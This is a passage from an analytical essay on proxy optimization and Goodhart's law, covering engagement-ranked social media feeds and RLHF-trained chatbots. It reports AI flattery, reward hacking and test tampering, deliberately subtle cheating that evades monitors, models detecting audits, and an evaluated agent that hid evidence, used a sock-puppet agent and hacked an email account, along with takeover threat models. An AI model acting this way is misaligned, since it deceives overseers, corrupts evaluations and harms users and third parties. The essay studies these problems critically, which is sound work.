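No minister or legislature can change the target for science as a whole. Scientists set much of it themselves, as editors, reviewers and members of hiring committees. That is how psychology raised its standards, half a century after Cohen's warning. A university that stops counting papers while others continue may lose funding, because funders expect papers too. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) suggests that funders could draw lots among the proposals that meet a standard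 of rigor, so that a longer list of papers would no longer improve anyone's chances.

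## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media is closer to the AI story than the other cases because its optimizer is a machine-learning system. In the cases so far, the optimizers were people, or committees that selected people. When a reader of Christiano's essay asked for evidence that the proxy story had begun, others pointed to social media.

### How a feed ranks posts

A platform like Facebook has many more posts available for each user than that user will ever look at. In engagement ranking, a model trained on past behavior predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each post. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll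 and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

The choice of weights has a large effect. In 2018 Facebook adopted a point system that Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described from leaked documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Ignoring the multipliers, suppose the model makes these predictions about two posts:

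| | Photo of a friend's dog | Insulting political post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of a substantial comment | 0.5% | 4% |
| Expected points | 0.45 | 1.54 |

The insulting post ranks far above the dog post, although the user is five times as likely to "like" the dog post. More than three quarters of the insulting post's points come from comments, and furious and kind comments count equally.

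### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018 and cited research showing that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends. He predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because staff feared that users would eventually leave. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that comments, likes and reshares had been falling in late 2017 and that the company came up with the plan quickly that December.

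MSI replaced an earlier proxy, time spent on the site, which had turned out to be a poor guide to whether the site was good for people. The company chose MSI because it looked closer to that goal. In the early stages of Christiano's story, people also replace flawed proxies with ones that look closer to what they want.

The fix partly worked. As Zuckerberg had predicted, time on the platform fell. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful, but when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse.

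Publishers and politicians had meanwhile worked out which posts the new formula promoted. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that its most divisive posts were spreading while its posts about animals and self-care were not. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that "you use what works" and these attacks got the most engagement.

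These documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and what publishers and politicians had told them, but weaker evidence of how the change affected politics. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had a motive to blame the algorithm, and a party that has become more hostile may also want to blame Facebook. A security firm measured a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise came in the 15 months after clashes about Catalan independence, when people would have been angry anyway. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

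Facebook's handling of proposed fixes is easier to judge. Its data scientists found that part of the ranking formula boosted posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing, and that reducing the boost reduced false content. Facebook reduced it for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But she told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI (meaningful social interactions) two years earlier to improve people's well-being, and was now using it to decide which improvements to make.

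Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that from 2017 Facebook's algorithm valued every emoji reaction, including the angry face, at five likes. Facebook later fixed this by cutting the value of the angry face to zero, and engagement did not change, according to a blog note, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*.

### Russell's stronger claim

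In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that an algorithm built to maximize clicks will learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, rather than just show them what they like to click on. People with extreme political views are more predictable, he argued, so the algorithm will push users toward extremes. He listed a resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

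Suppose a user clicks on 50 percent of moderate posts and 30 percent of extreme ones, but after seeing 20 extreme posts she acquires a taste for them and clicks on 80 percent. Over 100 posts, an all-moderate feed gets 50 clicks. An all-extreme feed gets 6 clicks from the first 20 posts and 64 from the other 80, for a total of 70. An algorithm that always picks the post most likely to be clicked next will show her only moderate posts, because at the start she is less likely to click on extreme ones. An algorithm that plans over the whole sequence could choose the extreme feed for its higher total.

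If she had clicked on 60 percent of extreme posts from the beginning, both algorithms would have shown her extreme posts, and nobody could have told from her feed which one was running. A feed full of extreme posts is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm selects posts for how they will change the user.

People who discuss Russell's claim often merge three theses that need separate evidence:

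- Feeds show users things they click on but don't endorse.
- Feeds spread divisive content.
- Feeds change users' views.

Russell's claim needs the last of these, and also needs the change to happen *because* it produces more clicks.

### Clicking without endorsing

Platforms watch what people do and assume it shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this assumption is mistaken for reasons beyond any one company's incentives. Many people seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms, and even a company that sincerely wanted to make them happy could misread their clicks.

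Milli and her co-authors tested whether Twitter's algorithm chose tweets that users wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

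Users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the tweets in the chronological set, but they rated its political choices 0.18 lower than the chronological set's political tweets. Both differences are small, and they support the thesis for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, but time spent would have been a poor guide to what they thought of the political tweets.

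Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study in which 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) filled in a questionnaire covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then compared each person's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts that person followed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them. This doesn't necessarily mean people didn't want to see those posts, since someone may have good reasons to read the other side. But Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, points out that people sometimes respond to a post because it angers them, and the platform treats the response as a sign that they want more.

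### Spreading division

The Twitter audit gives the clearest support for the second thesis. Compared with the chronological tweets, the tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or to the reader's own side (0.24). The chronological tweets came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so that choice can't explain the difference. The audit may even understate the difference, because people who have learned what the algorithm promotes write tweets to suit it, and those tweets appear in the chronological feed too.

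The evidence from Facebook is more mixed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election. These users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, as critics of the algorithm would expect, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's algorithm had apparently been promoting uncivil content while limiting the other two kinds.

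It is also unclear whether hostility causes the extra engagement. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. If that is right, an algorithm could spread hostility just by promoting political posts, since about a third of those in their participants' feeds were hostile. But an earlier field experiment found that toxic posts do attract engagement. The results may differ because the studies used different definitions or platforms.

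### Changing people's views

The 2020 experiments, which researchers ran with the cooperation of Facebook and Instagram's owner, Meta, are the main evidence against the third thesis. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, but Guess and his colleagues detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization over periods of up to three months. In a companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut by about a third the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources, and found no change in any of eight measures of attitudes. Researchers also found no effect on attitudes in similar experiments that removed reshared posts or political advertisements.

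Piccardi and colleagues got a different result by changing the feed more precisely, and without the platform's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. After three days of observation, the extension either moved hostile posts far down the feed or added more of them for a week.

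Users who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in Americans' feelings toward the opposing party. The shifts in anger and sadness that users reported while scrolling had disappeared by the final survey.

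In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the results from Meta. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

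Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views, as in the Meta experiment, but switching it on moved people to the right. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to take a negative view of Ukraine's president. The algorithm had shown them more conservative posts, more posts from activists and less than half as many from news organizations. Some of them began following conservative activists, and people who had started following such accounts before the experiment kept following them after switching the algorithm off. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off could therefore miss the algorithm's effect on people it had already influenced.

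This explanation is persuasive but not certain. The people who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The effect also came mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither switch changed how people felt about the two parties, so the experiment provides no evidence that the algorithm polarizes people.

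*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest and broadest experiment. The researchers tested five new ranking algorithms, three from a competition they held and two of their own, on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some of the 9,386 users kept their normal feeds, while the others got feeds that, for example, promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties or added news from reliable sources. Together, the new algorithms reduced the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Effects on well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence were too small to detect.

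Most of these results are consistent with each other. The chronological feed still contains many hostile posts, so switching feeds changes what a user sees much less than removing nine tenths of the hostile posts, as Piccardi's extension did. Views on a current news story are also easier to change than feelings about a party. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three YouTube experiments, on gun policy and the minimum wage, that also found limited effects.

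However, these experiments can all miss the same kind of harm. Each changes the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. If the algorithm does harm by leading politicians to be nastier, as the Polish party's team described, users in both groups see the nastier politicians, and comparing the groups will not reveal the harm. For the same reason, Stray and his co-authors expect their algorithms would do more good if a whole platform adopted them, which is plausible but untested.

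### Does the feed steer anything?

None of this tests Russell's full claim. X's algorithm seems to have changed some people's opinions, but nobody has shown that it selected posts because they would change people, or that anyone became more predictable.

The closest thing to a test is a paper Russell co-wrote with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. An algorithm that planned for long-term engagement made nearly all users' tastes converge. An algorithm that considered only the next click did this too, though less strongly. The researchers reduced the effect by penalizing an algorithm for moving users' tastes away from where they would have drifted under random recommendations. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but Carroll and colleagues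 acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. They also note a growing trend toward planning algorithms, which companies including YouTube and Meta are working on.

Christiano did not regard Facebook's feed as an early case of his own story. Ngo had suggested that the feed, in a weak sense, steers the future toward polarization. Christiano replied that it does so in roughly the sense that a toaster steers the world toward more toast. He thought any polarization was a by-product of getting clicks, and that improving the feed's ability to predict clicks would not make it better at polarizing people.

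Christiano thought A/B testing was much closer to the failure he described. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and keeps the version with the better numbers. He argued that running such tests on more users and over longer periods would steer the future toward whatever the company was measuring.

The imaginary user from earlier shows why the length of the test matters. After 20 posts, the extreme feed has 6 clicks and the moderate one has 10, so a company that ended its test there would reject the extreme feed. After 100 posts, the extreme feed leads by 70 to 50, so the company would adopt it. Neither feed has to plan, and nobody at the company has to know that the winning feed gets its extra clicks by changing people's tastes. Facebook judged changes to its feed by their effect on MSI and daily users, so something like Russell's mechanism could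 in principle operate through the company's tests even if every algorithm it tested was shortsighted, though it is unknown whether this has happened.

### Attempts to fix the feed

Platforms have long used other signals alongside engagement. Facebook was already surveying users about individual posts in 2015, and it trained models on the answers to rank clickbait lower, since people click on it and then dislike it. Users click far more often than they answer surveys, so engagement remains the main signal.

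Milli and her co-authors used their survey to test a feed that ranked tweets entirely by what users said they wanted. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten with the best ratings. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets by the user's opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. For many users, a more pleasant feed meant hearing less from people they disagreed with. (Companies that tune chatbots to win users' approval have a related problem.) When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without the same loss of opponents' tweets. However, they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, while a platform could choose from thousands.

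Another approach lets people state their values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users weight the values they care about. In its experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched those values and looked quite different from the engagement feed. Stanford HAI acknowledges that such a feed could also come to echo the user's own tastes.

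In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, people using the new algorithms spent about 0.4 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.3 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. A company could therefore make its feed a little less divisive without losing engagement, at least on X, but users may not appreciate the change.

Governments have focused mainly on making feeds more transparent and protecting children. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their ranking systems and to offer users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. If Gauthier and his colleagues are right, that option will do little for longtime users, because the accounts they follow already reflect the algorithm's suggestions. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken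 the act with an addictive design, including its highly personalized feed.

Dozens of U.S. states have sued Meta since 2023 over harm to young users, and New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalized feeds for children unless a parent consents. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. These cases and laws concern compulsive use. A U.S. law that told platforms how to rank political posts for adults would be much harder to defend in court because of the First Amendment.

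### The four questions for a feed

A machine-learning system ranks the posts, but people optimize too. Engineers set the weights, executives decide which tests count as successes, and publishers and parties adapt to the resulting ranking. The ranking system has no representation of what a conversation between friends is for, but the Polish party's staff changed their posts to suit it even though they understood the purpose of political debate.

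Users lose some control over which political posts they see, and perhaps some civility in politics. They may not notice. In Piccardi's experiment, 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, though many had just spent a week with an altered feed. They are more like Christiano's citizens, who can't perceive what has gone wrong, than like the Soviet customer without work boots. But the cases differ, because many Facebook users said when surveyed in 2018 that their feeds had got worse.

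Facebook's surveys worked as an audit of its feed, but the public learned the results only through a leak. Outsiders have since audited feeds with browser extensions, which don't need a platform's permission. A chronological feed is an obvious but flawed baseline for comparison, because the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow and what those people post.

Zuckerberg could change the weights at any time, and he did so when a change would do little to reduce engagement. He had much less reason to make changes that would reduce it substantially, because engagement brought in the advertising that made up nearly all of the company's $86 billion in revenue in 2020. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, expected that people would reverse manipulation of this kind. They have reversed parts of it, such as the points for angry faces, but feeds still mainly optimize for engagement.

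## Language models trained on human approval

Chatbots learn partly from which answers people say they prefer, much as Facebook's feed learns from what people click on. Christiano helped invent the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. RLHF deliberately uses these preferences as a proxy for quality, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

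### A model of what raters prefer

In RLHF, a language model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. After people have made many thousands of these comparisons, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can score any answer. The developers then have the language model write far more answers than people could rate, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

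The reward model's score predicts raters' preferences, which are themselves a proxy for answer quality. Raters sometimes prefer the worse answer, and the reward model sometimes mispredicts the raters. According to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*, two raters in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study agreed only about 73 percent of the time, and the reward model predicted people's choices correctly about 70 percent of the time. Raters may also favor long answers and answers that agree with the user, and the reward model can copy those biases.

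### The score that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers optimize too hard for such a score. Human raters would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those comparisons. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked them against the gold score, a second measure that police chiefs and school boards never have.

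One way to optimize is best-of-*n* sampling: the chatbot writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger *n* means more optimization. Gao and his co-authors measured how far this moves the answers from the starting model's usual output by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the average gold score, counted from the starting model's average, closely follows

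*d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is *a* − 2*bd*. It is positive at first, reaches zero at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and is negative after that. The gold score therefore peaks at *a*/(2*b*), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
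| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. The proxy score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress.

The researchers chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted afterward. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to better gold scores.

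Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. If longer answers are better in the reward model's training data, it may learn to reward length even past the point where length helps. They did not expect to see adversarial manipulation because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the formulas might break down for models capable of it.

Their experiment also leaves out raters' mistakes, since it treats the gold model's judgment as correct by definition. They recall an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this problem.

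Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods over-optimize too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, *M*. The gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of the divergence, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence passes log *M*, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimization, and continuing may do harm.

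More data helps, but slowly. Aouad and his co-authors increased *M* from 600 to 300,000, which raises the square root of log *M* by only about 40 percent. Their results fit the formula well, but they too used a model in place of human judges.

### Useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether selecting harder on a proxy eventually makes the true outcome worse depends on the tail of the error distribution. The errors in the earlier job applicant example were normally distributed, so harder selection kept improving the true outcome. With other error distributions, it can make the outcome worse.

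Suppose candidates have true values spread evenly between 0 (worthless) and 1 (perfect), and an employer keeps those whose true value plus error exceeds a cutoff. In the first case, errors follow an exponential distribution, so an error one point larger is one-eighth as likely. A perfect candidate needs one point less error to pass than a worthless one, so it is eight times as likely to pass, however high the cutoff is.

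In the second case, errors follow a power law in which the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*³. To pass a cutoff of 2, a perfect candidate needs an error of 1 and a worthless one needs an error of 2, which is again eight times rarer. But to pass a cutoff of 11, they need errors of 10 and 11, which are almost equally likely, so passing depends almost entirely on luck.

| Cutoff | Average true value, exponential errors | Average true value, power-law errors |
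|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 101 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the first case weak Goodhart, because over-optimizing is useless but does no damage. They call the second strong Goodhart, because it destroys gains that the employer already had. In this example the employer ends up no better off than by choosing at random. It can get much worse if the most extreme errors belong to the worst candidates. The true value can then fall without limit, even when the errors average zero. (The terms are not settled: Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, so they would class the power-law example as weak.)

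A high correlation between proxy and goal offers little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when errors have heavy tails, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 is safe only for picking roughly the top half of the candidates, and that safely picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They suspect that algorithms which change their users are especially likely to produce such errors. In a toy simulation of a recommendation algorithm, they used a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across all the settings they tried. The setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while another setting had a true score of 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real platforms.

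### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and by Sunday could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

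OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the post describes no experiment that isolated the cause.

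The update had done well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong call.

The A/B test was a poor audit measure because it was open to the same error it was supposed to catch. Someone who gives flattery a thumbs-up will probably also prefer the flattering model in a test. The expert testers were judging something other than user approval, but they had no number to compare with it.

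OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, as "meaningful social interactions" were for Facebook. But in 2019 Christiano listed reported satisfaction among the things that are easy to measure, and a chatbot could learn to raise it without making anyone's life better.

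### Cheating on the test

Flattery is a mild form of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its training signal or test without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early example, a program that learned to drive in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race.

Language models that write code have more options, such as writing code that recognizes a test and produces the expected output, or tampering with the test itself. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking* reports that in 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found such behavior in 1 to 2 percent of task attempts by OpenAI's o3 model, and that the rate was 43 times higher when the scoring function was visible. This fits Campbell's law, though the tasks with visible scoring may have differed in other ways, and the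 count misses any cheating that the evaluators didn't notice.

Reward hacking has persisted as models have improved. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reports Anthropic and OpenAI publish with new models still describe reward hacking, and that some hacks have caused real-world incidents.

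The hacks have also become more deliberate. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that older systems usually found tricks by trial and error, whereas recent models often choose them after reasoning about how they will be evaluated. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes hacking a reward from reasoning about it. The boat program hacked its reward without any concept of a reward. A newer model might consider faking a test result, conclude that a grader would probably catch it, and do the task properly. A developer who only counts hacks would not notice that this model behaves well only because it expects to be caught otherwise.

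Punishing the hacks that a monitor detects can make this worse. Suppose a model can honestly solve a certain kind of task half the time. A pass earns 1 point, a failure earns nothing, and getting caught cheating costs 1 point. Cheating always passes the test, but an automated monitor catches 90 percent of crude hacks and 10 percent of subtle ones. On average,

- honest work earns 0.5 points,
- crude hacks lose 0.8,
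- subtle hacks earn 0.8.

Training will therefore remove the crude hacks and encourage the subtle ones. The monitor will flag far fewer attempts, which will look like success. American schools' reports of violence fell in a similar way.

Hu and colleagues propose a way around this. When the monitor catches a hack, they confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters instead of penalizing it, and they delete those parameters after training. This also prevented hacks that the monitors couldn't detect, though so far the researchers have tried it only with small models and simple monitors. There is no obvious way to do the same with a person, such as a police commander.

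### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He put the chance at about even if development continues as fast as possible.

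Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano was concerned partly because training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and the systems are learning to game the grading. His example came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers stood in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and broke into a maintainer's email. One case can't show how often this happens, but the agent's behavior went far beyond flattery.

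This kind of takeover sounds more like the influence-seeking story than the proxy story. An earlier talk by Christiano, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, explains how the proxy story could lead to the influence-seeking one. He describes a range of ways to get an undeserved high score: flattering the person who gives it, writing code that fools that person's tests, falsifying logs, and taking control of the server that an investigator would need to inspect. In the most extreme case, AI systems collectively disempower people so that nobody can go back and lower the scores.

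Christiano did not expect systems to move steadily along this range, since a developer who catches a hack will give it a low score. But a system can avoid low scores either by not cheating or by cheating only when nobody will be able to find out and correct the score. He said it was unclear which of these behaviors training would produce. He also expected that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance. The hacks of 2025 and 2026 are evidence that models cheat, and some are evidence that they do so deliberately. They don't yet show which behavior training will produce as models get better at predicting what people will notice.

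### An optimizer that can be replaced in a day

The training process does most of the optimizing, by adjusting a model toward whatever scores well, though recent models do some themselves when they reason about the grader. A model has no career to lose, no court can punish it, and a developer can't count on it to have a conscience. The updated GPT-4o flattered people even though OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage sycophancy. An English hospital manager or a Chicago teacher could be a "saint" in Bevan and Hood's sense and refuse to cheat even when refusing hurt them personally. A developer who wants a model to refuse in the same way has to train it to do so, using signals that can be gamed.

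Users lose honest advice, and developers lose reliable information about what their models can do. Flattery can also make the loss harder to notice. Someone whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may end up worse informed but more satisfied, like the deceived investors in the proxy story. In 2025, though, enough people noticed the flattery that OpenAI saw the problem within days and thanked those who had spoken up.

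Finding the gap will be harder if models can recognize an audit. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, attaching no stakes to a second measure, as with NAEP, isn't enough, because the model may treat that measure like any other test. Outside researchers can also look for problems, but companies have some control over the researchers they employ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that Google held up their paper while one of them worked there, because it named YouTube among the platforms with a proxy problem.

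The great advantage over the human cases is that developers can correct a language model quickly. Congress took almost 14 years to replace No Child Left Behind, and a police department can't restore last year's commanders, but OpenAI replaced its model for everyone in about a day. Developers can also collect new ratings and retrain the reward model partway through training. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the more often they do this, the more it adds to the final score. However, a bad update also reaches everyone at once, whereas a cheating teacher affects one classroom.

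All of this depends on someone noticing the problem and being willing to act on it. OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing an update that was a few days old. Competition could make a larger sacrifice much harder, and Christiano warned of a race to the bottom among developers. According to the summary of his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

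## How alignment researchers received the story

Christiano published his essay in March 2019 on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Its readers already knew a good deal about institutions run by metrics. In the comments, some readers believed the proxy story because something like it had happened before, while others set it aside as an old social problem. Commenters also raised objections unrelated to the resemblance.

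### What the readers already knew

In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay about competitions that leave everyone worse off. Competitors who give up some other value get ahead, so the rest have to give it up too. His examples included arms races, schools, and scientists who keep using bad statistics because the first to stop would be at a disadvantage. Alexander thought such races usually stopped short of disaster, partly because companies needed human workers and customers. He worried that technology would remove that protection.

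Scott Garrabrant posted the first version of his four-part classification of Goodhart's law on LessWrong at the end of 2017. An early commenter on Christiano's essay used the law's name as a verb, misspelled "goodhearting", without explaining it.

The comparison between AI and companies had a worse reputation, because critics had used it against the field. In December 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that when Silicon Valley imagines a machine destroying the world in pursuit of a single goal, it is picturing its own companies. Alexander replied the next month with an essay called *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, had argued that corporations are poor models of a superintelligence, since outsiders can often spot a company's mistakes. Readers who remembered these arguments had some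 reason to be wary of a story in which AI behaves like a badly run company, though we can only guess whether this affected anyone's opinion of Christiano's story.

### Old news

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who now covers AI full time, asked in a comment under Christiano's essay whether it described a future AI catastrophe or was "just a description of current events". He thought the problem had been quite bad before machine learning existed and that machine learning had already made it much worse. He believed the story and wanted to know what someone should do if it had already happened. His comment was one of the three most popular in the thread, and the one reply to it suggested getting a job at a company that controls an important algorithm.

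Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing large-scale suffering in the future, was more doubtful. He pointed out that people often optimize for what is easy to measure, especially in organizations, and that organizations usually keep influence-seekers somewhat in check. He called these "perennial issues" that advanced AI might make better or worse. His question prompted Christiano to explain why machine learning favors goals that can be checked. Baumann's comment is the clearest use of the story's resemblance to existing organizational problems to argue that it gives no particular reason to worry about AI, but he applied the argument to both halves of the essay.

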